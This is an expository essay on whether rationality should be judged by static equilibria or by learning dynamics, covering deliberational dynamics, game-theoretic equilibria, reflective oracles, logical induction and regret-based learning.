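Armendt also points out that deliberation takes time and effort, so stopping early can be rational. This seems right, but it makes the advice depend on the path. A man who must leave at once goes to Aleppo if he starts at 0.2 and stays in Damascus if he starts at 0.9. Armendt accepts this. He suggests that you can "just pick" once you see that the problem is unstable, a shortcut that Arntzenius and Joyce could also accept.

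*Dicing with death* points out that if deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation must break the tie. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a harder objection by asking what happens if Death can also foresee how the tie will be broken. The man is then certain to die, and being undecided is no better than being resolved to go to Aleppo. In our example, he values his position at 4.5 while undecided, but he will get 0 if he stays and −1 if he goes.

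The man's deliberation has brought his beliefs into line with his inclinations, but if Death can foresee how he will break the tie, he is wrong to think his odds of survival are even. The web article *Death in Damascus* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an objection in which this mistake costs the agent money. Someone offers the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At even odds, the ticket seems to be worth $5.50, so an agent at equilibrium buys it, and against a perfect predictor it always loses the dollar. Plommer (2015) also argues, in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, that Arntzenius's proposal often rests on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities.

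### Where deliberation starts

Skyrms also describes a "Nice Demon", which rewards agents for doing what it predicted. If predicted, Act 1 yields 1 and Act 2 yields 2. An unpredicted act yields nothing. Both acts are ratifiable. If the agent trusts the demon completely and chooses Act 1 with probability *q*, then under CDT the expected value of Act 1 is *q* and that of Act 2 is 2(1 − *q*).

Act 1 is better whenever *q* is above 2/3. An agent that starts with *q* at 0.9, as in Skyrms's version, values Act 1 at 0.9 and Act 2 at 0.2, and a cautious deliberator becomes more and more certain of Act 1. If it started at 0.6, it would value Act 1 at 0.6 and Act 2 at 0.8, move towards Act 2 and earn twice as much. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction, and the border between the two basins is at 2/3. An EDT agent values Act 1 at 1 and Act 2 at 2 wherever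 it starts, so it takes Act 2.

The dynamic account explains why the CDT agent settles for 1 here, but that doesn't make its choice look better. The agent earns less only because it started out expecting to choose Act 1.

An EDT agent's starting point can matter too. According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent that reflects on its own beliefs and desires ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger sets out an argument by Skyrms that most deliberators never reach that choice. Skyrms assumes that the agent's act provides less evidence about the opaque box as the agent becomes more certain of what it will do. For example, let *x* be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and suppose the probability of the million is higher by 3.2*x*(1 − *x*) if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. The difference is 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided and zero when it is certain.

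Taking one box looks better whenever the difference exceeds 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000, which it does for every *x* between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. An agent that starts anywhere in that range moves towards taking one box and settles at about 0.0003. To end up taking both, it would have to start out more than 99.97% sure that it will. EDT and CDT agree when the agent is certain to take both boxes, but almost no evidential deliberator reaches that point. Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and constructs plausible models in which evidential deliberation does end in taking both boxes. He finds that the two theories still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choices.

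Skyrms also applied his approach to games. Each player knows the others' starting probabilities and the rule they follow, so each can work through the others' calculations and update its beliefs about what they will do. Pacuit explains that under these assumptions, the players are all at rest exactly when they are at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

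Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and the process of deliberation can help determine which one the players reach. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) examines a second rule of Skyrms's, called Darwin, which multiplies the probability of each act by its expected utility and divides by the expected utility of the status quo. In Harper's first game, one player threatens another, who can comply or defy. Compliance gives the threatener 1 and the other player 0.5. After defiance, carrying out the threat leaves both with nothing, whereas backing down gives the threatener 0.5 and the defier 1. Complying with a threat that the threatener would carry out is a Nash equilibrium, and so is defying a threatener who would back down. If every option starts at 0.5, the probability of backing down rises to 0.6, then 0.69, then 0.78, the probability of defiance soon follows, and both tend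 to 1. This seems right, because a threatener who has been defied has no reason to carry out the threat.

Harper's second game has a less satisfactory outcome. The first player can stop the game and take 0.6, or play Left or Right. If the first player doesn't stop, the second must reply without knowing which the first chose, and does best by matching it. Left gives the first player 1 if matched and 0 if not, while Right gives 0.2 if matched and 0.8 if not. If all options start out equally likely, Left and Right are each worth 0.5 to the first player, who moves towards stopping. Since Left and Right stay equally likely, the second player learns nothing that favours either reply. The process ends with the first player taking 0.6.

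Harper argues that rational players would do better. A first player planning to go right should expect the second to match, which yields 0.2 and is worse than stopping. So a second player who gets to move should infer that the first went left and should match, which makes Left worth 1. To reach this outcome, the process must start with Left more likely than Right, or with a probability above 0.6 that the second player replies left. Harper notes that criticising a starting point in this way means reasoning about the game much as classical game theorists do. The dynamic account may therefore need a static argument to justify its starting point.

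### Evolution and Bayesian learning

The Darwin rule is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population. It has the same form as Bayes's rule:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it assigns to what the agent observes. Suppose two hypotheses start with weights of 0.5 each and have likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4. The average likelihood is 0.6, so the new weights are 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.67 and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.33. If two types of bird each make up half of a population and have fitnesses of 0.8 and 0.4, the same calculation gives their shares in the next generation. This similarity is one of Demski's reasons for taking a dynamic view even of Bayesian learning.

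The likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how much weight its rivals have, but the fitness of an animal often depends on which other animals are around. If fitnesses are fixed, the fittest type takes over from any starting mix that includes it, but if they change with the mix, the final mix may depend on the starting one.

Harper also found that deliberation under the Darwin rule isn't always a form of Bayesian learning. Suppose that in the threat game, the player facing the threat learns about the threatener only from its own changing inclinations. Its conditional probabilities for the threatener's choice should then stay fixed. But for the second and third steps to fit this assumption, one of those probabilities would have to be 1.2, which is impossible.

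Evolution can lead to an equilibrium without anyone reasoning about it. The web essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes a "low rationality" approach to game theory, in which strategies that do better spread through trial and error, imitation or reinforcement. The players don't need common knowledge of one another's rationality.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. If everyone plays such a strategy, a small group playing another cannot spread. Write u(s, t) for the payoff to *s* against *t*. Then *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *t*, either

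u(s, s) > u(t, s), or u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

Suppose two people who meet each get 1 if both play A, and 0 otherwise. "Everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if a few people play A, they occasionally meet each other and get 1, while B-players always get 0, so A spreads and B is not evolutionarily stable.

Demski describes evolutionary stability as a partial fix for Nash equilibrium, since it rules out points that would not attract a population at all but does not measure the size of the basins of attraction. Suppose two people who meet get 1 each if both play A, 2 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable. The worse convention, A, takes over whenever more than two thirds of people start with it, by the same calculation as for the Nice Demon, with the population in the demon's place.

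### Learners who go in circles

Some learning processes never come to rest. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose options in proportion to how often it has chosen them so far, and gives the best reply. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that two such learners can cycle for ever in a game like this one, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
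| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At Top and Centre, the row player earns 1 and the column player nothing. The column player eventually switches to Right, then the row player to Middle, then the column player to Left, and so on through the six cells in which someone earns 1. The players stay in each cell longer than in the last, because it takes more and more rounds to outweigh the accumulated record, so even the long-run frequencies of their choices don't settle.

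In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time and earn 1/3 each per round, or 2/3 between them. The learners cycle instead of reaching this equilibrium, and they are better off because they earn 1 between them in every round.

A correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, fits this behaviour better. It is a probability distribution over combinations of acts such that no player, knowing only its own part, would gain by doing something else. In this game, suppose a mediator picks one of the six cells at random and tells each player only its own part. If the row player hears "Top", it knows that the column player has heard "Centre" or "Right" with equal probability. Top and Middle are then each worth 1/2 to the row player and Bottom is worth nothing, so it has no reason to disobey. The other cases work in the same way, and each player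 earns 1/2 on average.

Learners can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that if players make calibrated forecasts of one another and choose their best replies to those forecasts, their long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, acts given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved the same for a simpler rule that requires no forecasts. Each player considers how much more it would have earned if, every time it played its latest act, it had played some other act instead. It switches to that act with a probability proportional to the missed gain.

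Under this rule, the average missed gain shrinks towards zero. Once no player could have gained by replacing one act with another every time they played it, the frequencies of the players' combinations of acts form a correlated equilibrium. The players' shared history coordinates their acts, so they don't need a mediator. The frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, but the players may keep changing their acts from round to round, and the theorem doesn't say which equilibrium the frequencies will be near.

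Correlated equilibrium can also be supported by a static argument, which Skyrms explains Aumann gave in 1987 by assuming that the players have common knowledge of one another's rationality. In Skyrms's terms, each player is sure that it will choose a ratifiable act. If the players also share a prior, they are at a correlated equilibrium, and if they already know what they will do, that equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Aumann's argument assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent with one another, while in the learning theorems experience brings the players' behaviour into a similar pattern.

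### What learning rules cannot guarantee

It would help the static view if some reasonable learning rule always led to a Nash equilibrium. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell studied a large class of rules they call uncoupled, in which a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current mixed strategies and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule running in continuous time is guaranteed to lead to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

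Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the other players' current strategies leave you indifferent between your options. Any mixture of your options might then be your part of the equilibrium, depending on payoffs that your rule ignores. Since the rule must not move you away from an equilibrium, it has to leave your mixture unchanged in all these cases. So if your mixture is slightly off, your rule won't correct it.

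This result doesn't apply to the players in Skyrms's games, who know one another's payoffs, and it holds only if chance and memory are ruled out. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium (one without mixed strategies) in every game that has one. But they get there by a kind of search, trying combinations until everyone is content to stay, which may take a very long time.

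In 2023, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved that for some games, no learning rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule can use everyone's payoffs. They treat a learning rule as any continuous process that takes the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones. Their strict definition of convergence requires the Nash equilibria to be the only states that the process can keep returning to under arbitrarily small disturbances.

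The games in this proof are degenerate: they depend on exact ties between payoffs that a small change would break. The paper conjectures that the result extends to other games if the rule must also be feasible to compute. It also gives a stronger result for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some small amount by switching. If that amount is small enough, there is a set of games in which no rule converges even to the approximate equilibria, and this set has positive measure, so these games are not just isolated exceptions.

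Learners do reach Nash equilibrium in many games, and neither theorem shows that they generally fail to. But there is no general guarantee that they will, so a theorist can't take any Nash equilibrium and assume that learning explains how the players got there. Researchers have also tried to use the payoff table alone to predict where learners end up. One conjecture matched each long-run destination of the replicator equation with a set of outcomes that players cannot leave by individually improving their payoffs. In 2025, Oliver Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that this conjecture is false in general, though it holds for some classes of games.

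### Reflective oracles

An agent that reasons about another agent like itself must predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other predicts the first will do, and so on. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a static solution based on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can give the oracle a program and a number *r* and ask whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above *r*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal. The program can consult the same oracle.

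Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Similarly, the man in Damascus wants to do the opposite of what Death predicted, and he is stable only when he is undecided.

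A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of oracle answers is consistent for all programs that can query the oracle at once. CDT agents that consult the same reflective oracle can then reason about one another without an infinite regress, and they play Nash equilibria. If a game has several equilibria, which one they play depends on the oracle.

This shows that consistent beliefs exist, but not how a limited reasoner could find them. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that an algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle by revising its guesses, and that each guess eventually settles. But there is no general way to tell when a guess has settled, so an agent that has to decide can't know when to trust it. Demski told Wentworth that reflective oracles give an idealised picture of static rationality, with unlimited computing power, and that their problems are typical of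 the static approach. He admitted that he had overstated things when he sometimes said that they essentially solved the static picture.

### In defence of equilibrium analysis

The main argument for studying equilibria is that we seldom know the details of how people or animals learn. A prediction that holds for many learning rules can be more useful than a detailed account of one rule that nobody follows. For example, we found the 0.45 in Death in Damascus from the payoffs and the man's trust in the predictor, without knowing his starting point or his index of caution, and any good-seeking rule has that same fixed point. Players who follow Foster and Vohra's procedure learn differently from players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's, but both approach the set of correlated equilibria.

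Equilibrium analysis can also show that a process has stopped at a bad outcome. Harper could criticise the outcome of his second game because he had an independent argument about what rational players would do. If we judged the players only by whether they followed the Darwin rule, we would find nothing to criticise.

Some writers seem to treat the equilibrium itself as the core of rationality, and the path to it as at most a helpful illustration. A commenter under *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* raises the more basic question of whether any argument could persuade these writers that the dynamics bear on rationality itself, and are not just useful for predicting how limited agents will behave.

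The Nice Demon case partly answers this question. Two CDT agents can have the same options, utilities and trust in the demon, and can follow the same rule without a mistake, yet one ends up with 1 and the other with 2, both at an equilibrium. A theorist who thinks the first agent went wrong has to criticise either CDT or the agent's initial expectations. Otherwise, the theorist has to accept that what is rational for the agents to do depends on where they began.

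## By what standard is a learner rational if any single choice may be wrong?

Skyrms's deliberators may end up in different places, but they never miscalculate what their options are worth. Real agents often do. Suppose a driver has to visit twenty addresses and return to where she started. A map gives her all the information she needs to find the shortest route, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare, so she picks one that looks good.

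In 1976, the economist Herbert Simon distinguished two standards of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals, given the conditions the agent faces. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If the driver spends ten minutes swapping stops around and ends up with a route 3% longer than the shortest, she falls short by the substantive standard but may have done nothing wrong by the procedural one, since another day of planning would take more time than it saved. Simon thought economists had mostly studied substantive rationality, which lets them predict behaviour from people's goals and circumstances alone, while psychologists had mostly studied the procedural kind.

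A static theorist who asks which option is best normally wants a substantive answer. Procedural rationality isn't necessarily dynamic, because we can judge one act of deliberation in isolation. But it is hard to say whether ten minutes of swapping stops was appropriate without asking how well the method has worked for her before, and whether she would have changed it if it had worked badly.

### From limited computation to learning

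The argument for a dynamic standard has six steps:

1. An embedded agent has limited computing power, so it does not know everything that follows from what it believes.
2. It may therefore misjudge any particular case, because it has not worked out what is true or because it has not worked out how to act on what it knows.
3. So it cannot meet a standard that requires it to choose correctly every time.
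4. A standard of rationality for an agent should be one that the agent can meet.
5. An agent that keeps facing choices can get better at making them.
6. So the standard should concern how the agent's beliefs and choices change.

The first step is to state that reasoners are not logically omniscient, which the usual theory of probability does not allow. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. Most of us would give φ a probability of 10%, but the laws of probability rule this out. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, then every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of "1 + 1 = 2". If φ is false, its probability must be zero.

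One could reject the fourth step and treat perfect reasoning as an ideal that real agents approximate, but that ideal can be a poor guide to what they should do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The standard advice is to calculate the digit, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. If the digit is 1, a perfect reasoner would choose it over the 0.6, but someone who can't calculate it should surely take the 0.6.

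The argument's last step can also be challenged, because a standard could apply to single choices and still allow for an agent's limits. For example, it could require the best choice the agent can reach with ten hours of computing. Oesterheld and his co-authors say that no general theory of this kind can exist. Finding the best use of the ten hours is itself a problem, and may be harder than the original one. Under Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, the agent's designer has to solve that problem instead. So the argument doesn't rule out every standard for single choices, but it makes it doubtful that a limited agent could apply one to itself.

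*The Learning Agent* (Bradley, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing theories that require only consistent attitudes. Such a theory is too demanding, because people lack the resources to form opinions about every contingency. It is also too weak, because consistent beliefs may have nothing to do with the truth. The woman with the boat could believe, without inconsistency, that red skies bring calm seas. As one remedy, Bradley considers requiring an agent to improve its opinions over time in response to what it learns.

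### Pricing a digit of pi

A traditional argument for the laws of probability treats your probability for a claim as the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If your prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose, known as a Dutch book. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that you don't to guarantee your loss. If you would pay 10 cents for a ticket on φ, a bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 3 can sell you one knowing that φ is false, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from such bets.

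The same researchers had already proposed a weaker requirement. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask only that an agent avoid unlimited losses to opponents who are also short of computing power. They represent the agent's beliefs as a market that opens once a day:

- Every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a price between 0 and $1. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n* is the agent's probability for the sentence on that day.
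- In the background, a slow process of proof adds new theorems each day.
- Traders are computer programs that look at the prices so far and place orders, which the agent must accept at the day's prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*.

To value a trader's holdings on a given day, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. Let *Tᵢ* be its trades on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and let *W* be one of these assignments. The trader exploits the market if the values

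W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

taken over all days *n* and all assignments *W* that fit the theorems on day *n*, have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and an agent with such prices is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, the proof arrives on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. Just before the proof arrives, the trader has spent $4.50 and might still lose it all. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so its price must move towards $1.

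Now consider a series of claims that some digit of pi is a 7, with the digits so far apart that nobody could calculate each one in time. If the day's price is often 8 cents and a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who buys at that price gains an average of 2 cents a share. If the price is often 12 cents, a trader can gain by selling. So unless an efficient method can pick out in advance digits that are more or less likely to be 7s, the price on the day approaches 10 cents:

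Pₙ("the *n*th digit in the series is a 7") → 0.1

When the proof process eventually reaches a particular digit, its price moves to $0 or $1. A perfect reasoner would have set that price at the start, but 10 cents was the right price for an agent that couldn't yet calculate the digit.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns well before it has proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The market learns to price the three possible outputs for each new input at a total of about $1, long before it can determine which is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

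### Incoherent every day, coherent in the limit

On any given day, a logical inductor's prices may break the laws of probability. For example, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and "B" at 1 cent, though "A and B" can't be true unless "B" is. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is never fully coherent, because each day it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences and leaves infinitely many theorems at zero.

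In the limit, however, every price settles. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The final prices also obey the laws of probability, because traders could profit from any lasting violation in a similar way. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and "A or B" stayed 5 cents cheaper than the combined price of A and B. A trader could buy a share in "A or B" and sell one each in A and B, gaining 5 cents every day.

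The algorithm shows that a computer can satisfy the criterion. It requires traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at a higher one does neither at some price in between. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

This standard also handles sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". That sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A logical inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents.

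Demski regards logical induction as the best example of the dynamic view applied to belief, but it isn't a theory of choice. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. One also can't simply put its prices into the expected utility formula. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, Garrabrant found that this fails because an agent also needs beliefs about what would follow from acts it doesn't take. The problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills involves the same difficulty.

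### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore apply a similar idea directly to choice. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each round *t*, it estimates the reward it will get, *eₜ*, chooses an option, and receives a reward *rₜ* between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't specify what reward the other options would have given.

The agent also has a class of hypotheses, such as all rules a computer can evaluate within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two conditions.

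An agent satisfies *no overestimation* if its estimates are not too high on average in the long run, meaning that (1/T) Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ) has no limit above zero as *T* grows.

*Coverage* requires the agent to have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test the hypothesis in infinitely many rounds by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

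If the rewards a hypothesis promises prove accurate, the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the promised rewards. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much in some way.

Suppose that in every round, one option pays a hard-to-compute binary digit of pi, a new one each time, and the other pays a sure 0.4. Three hypotheses are enough to show what happens:

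| Recommended option | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.49 | about 0.5 | about +1,000 |
| Digit | 0.9 | about 0.5 | about −40,000 |

The sure payment always delivers the promised 0.4, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.4. The promise of 0.49 for the digit also holds up, so the estimate must rise to at least 0.49. The same is true of 0.499 and so on, so the estimate must be at least 0.5 in the limit. The agent can keep rejecting the promise of 0.9 as long as it occasionally tests that promise.

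Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must earn at least 0.5 a round on average. The sure payment is too small for that, so it has to take the digit in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero. If the sure payment were 0.6, the agent would learn to take that instead. This assumes that the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, which nobody has proved for pi.

An agent that could calculate every digit would take the 0.4 whenever the digit was 0, and earn 0.7 a round on average. Compared with that agent, the learner chooses wrongly in about half of all rounds and never improves, but it is still fully rational by the standard of Oesterheld and colleagues.

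They prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. It then deducts the bid from the winner's account and pays in the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon runs out of money. Each account also receives an allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round *t* for the *i*th hypothesis. Every hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it gets further chances to bid. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent's average overestimate can't exceed the average of these totals.

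The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

### What these learners achieve

The example with the digit is a case of a more general result. Suppose that in each round the agent can easily identify a certain option, and can easily calculate a number *μₜ* for it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of these numbers,

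(1/T) Σₜ rₜ ≥ (1/T) Σₜ μₜ

under any of three conditions:

- **Guaranteed payoffs:** the option always pays at least *μₜ*.
- **Random lotteries:** the option's payoffs are independent random draws with means *μₜ*. The result then holds with probability 1.
- **Pseudo-random lotteries:** the payoffs may be fixed in advance, like the digits of pi, but no rule within the agent's computing power can select rounds in which they average more or less than *μₜ*.

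The agent comes to do at least as well as the best such lottery without starting from a rule to maximise expected value. This happens because a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and predicts slightly less than its mean payoff holds up, since the lottery pays at least that much on average. The researchers also prove a "folk theorem" for two such learners who play a game against each other. The learners can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed option.

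### Regret

Researchers who study learning more often use regret, which compares the learner's reward with that of the best strategy in a chosen class *H*. After *T* rounds, regret is

R(T) = maxₕ Σₜ rₜ(h) − Σₜ rₜ

where *rₜ(h)* is the reward that the option recommended by strategy *h* would have earned in round *t*. Suppose the learner plays the digit game for 1,000 rounds, 503 of the digits are 1s, and it earns 480. If the class contains only "always take the digit" and "always take 0.4", the better strategy would have earned 503, so the regret is 23. Calculating every digit would have earned about 702, but that strategy isn't in the class.

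A regret bound is sublinear if it guarantees that R(T)/T tends to zero. In the long run, the learner then does as well per round as the best strategy in the class, even without knowing at the start which one that is. But this allows infinitely many mistakes. A learner that makes a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 1,000 mistakes after a million rounds, yet its average loss tends to zero. The guarantee is also worth little if every strategy in the class is poor, or if an early mistake leads into a trap that makes all later rounds worse.

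The formula also holds the rest of the world fixed while it swaps one choice for another, which is misleading if rewards depend on predictions of what the learner will do. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes the first of two options with probability *p*. The first option's reward is 1/4 + p/2, and the second's is p/4 higher. An agent that always takes the first earns 0.75 a round, but its regret is 0.25 a round because the second would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second has no regret but earns only 0.25 a round, the lowest expected reward possible. Policy regret avoids this problem by comparing the learner's reward with what it would have earned by following another strategy from the beginning.

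### Changing one's mind without new certainties

In the traditional Bayesian account of learning, probabilities change only when the agent becomes certain of some evidence *E*, and its new probability for a hypothesis *H* is then its old probability for *H* given *E*. Logical inductors don't fit this account, because they can change their probabilities just by calculating for longer.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that updating only on evidence we are certain of is too narrow a rule for ordinary observation. C. I. Lewis had held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Jeffrey replied that experience often changes our probabilities without making us certain of anything, as when we look at a piece of cloth by candlelight and can't quite tell its colour.

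Suppose the woman with the boat looks out through mist and comes to think there is a 70% chance that the sky is red. She gives a storm a probability of 0.2 on red mornings and 0.05 on others. Her new probability of a storm is then

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155

which is below her threshold of 0.18, so she should go out. If she had been certain that the sky was red, she should have stayed ashore. This calculation is now known as Jeffrey conditioning. It still assumes that her glance at the sky didn't change how likely she thinks storms are on red mornings.

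On Jeffrey's later view, radical probabilism, even that assumption is optional. A rational agent need not follow any fixed rule for updating on evidence, but there are still constraints on how its beliefs may move. Demski took up this view in a 2020 essay, *Radical Probabilism*. A central constraint is that an agent's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have tomorrow:

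P_today(H) = E_today[P_tomorrow(H)]

If someone's probability of a storm is 0.2 today and she expects it to be 0.3 tomorrow, she would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the storm comes for 20 cents today and expect to buy it back for 30. Bayesian updating satisfies the constraint that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, but so do many other ways of changing one's mind.

Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any series of claims that a program can generate efficiently, the gap between the inductor's current probability and the probability it expects to assign at a later date tends to zero. They also show why this condition isn't enough. An agent could give a claim a probability of 0.5 while expecting to become certain of the claim if it is false and certain of its opposite if it is true. Its expected later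 probability is still 0.5, so it meets the condition even though it expects to be completely wrong.

Logical inductors avoid this through another property, called self-trust. Roughly, if you told one that it would later give a claim a probability above *p*, it would now give the claim a probability of at least *p*. The exact theorem requires that the inductor's information about its later probabilities be slightly imprecise. With exact information, it could make better predictions than its later self about sentences such as "I will later give this sentence a probability below 50%".

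Constraints like these don't make an agent learn. An agent that never changes its mind, and expects not to, satisfies the equation. Logical inductors learn because a trader could otherwise profit from what they overlook.

### Guarantees that may come too late

The guarantees for logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents concern behaviour in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, however badly, the result is still a logical inductor, so it could price every sentence at zero for a million years and still qualify. Much the same is true of boundedly rational inductive agents, since a finite number of bad rounds doesn't change a long-run average. An agent could therefore behave in any way throughout a finite life without violating either standard. In his discussion with Wentworth, Demski accepted that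 this is a weakness of such theories, and said he had sometimes treated one-shot rationality as the harder case, to consider later.

One reply is that these are minimum standards. If an agent would go on pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents however long it had to think, its way of thinking is defective now. That seems right, but we can criticise an agent this way only if we know how it would carry on. We can't use these standards to certify an agent as rational, or to criticise a finite stretch of behaviour by itself.

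A better reply is to prove guarantees that hold after a definite number of rounds. For small classes of strategies, such results are well established. Suppose a learner chooses among *N* strategies, sees after each round what all of them would have earned, and gives each a probability that grows exponentially with its past earnings. If the learner sets the rate of growth well, its expected regret after *T* rounds is at most

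√(T × ln N / 2)

With ten strategies and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 107, or about 0.01 a round. With a million strategies and ten rounds, it comes to 8.3 out of a possible 10, which guarantees very little.

The bound grows with the number of strategies, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class. A learner can still get finite-time guarantees by giving some strategies more initial weight than others, but the guarantee is weaker for strategies with little initial weight. These guarantees therefore depend on something like a prior, which the static view takes as given.

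In 2025, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy derived finite-time regret bounds for learners that don't have an exact model of the world among their hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions over the outcomes of a choice, and the world may follow any of them. This suits an embedded agent such as Emmy. But Appel and Kosoy don't address how much computation their learners need, and limited computation was the reason for no longer requiring every single choice to be correct. Garrabrant and colleagues do take computation into account, but they describe their bounds on the speed of convergence as poor.

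### Better by what measure?

To say that a learner has improved, we must be able to compare its earlier and later performance. A defender of the static view can argue that only a static theory lets us do this. When we say that the learner in the digit game does better by earning 0.5 a round instead of 0.4, we seem to assume that the digit was the better option, which is a static judgement.

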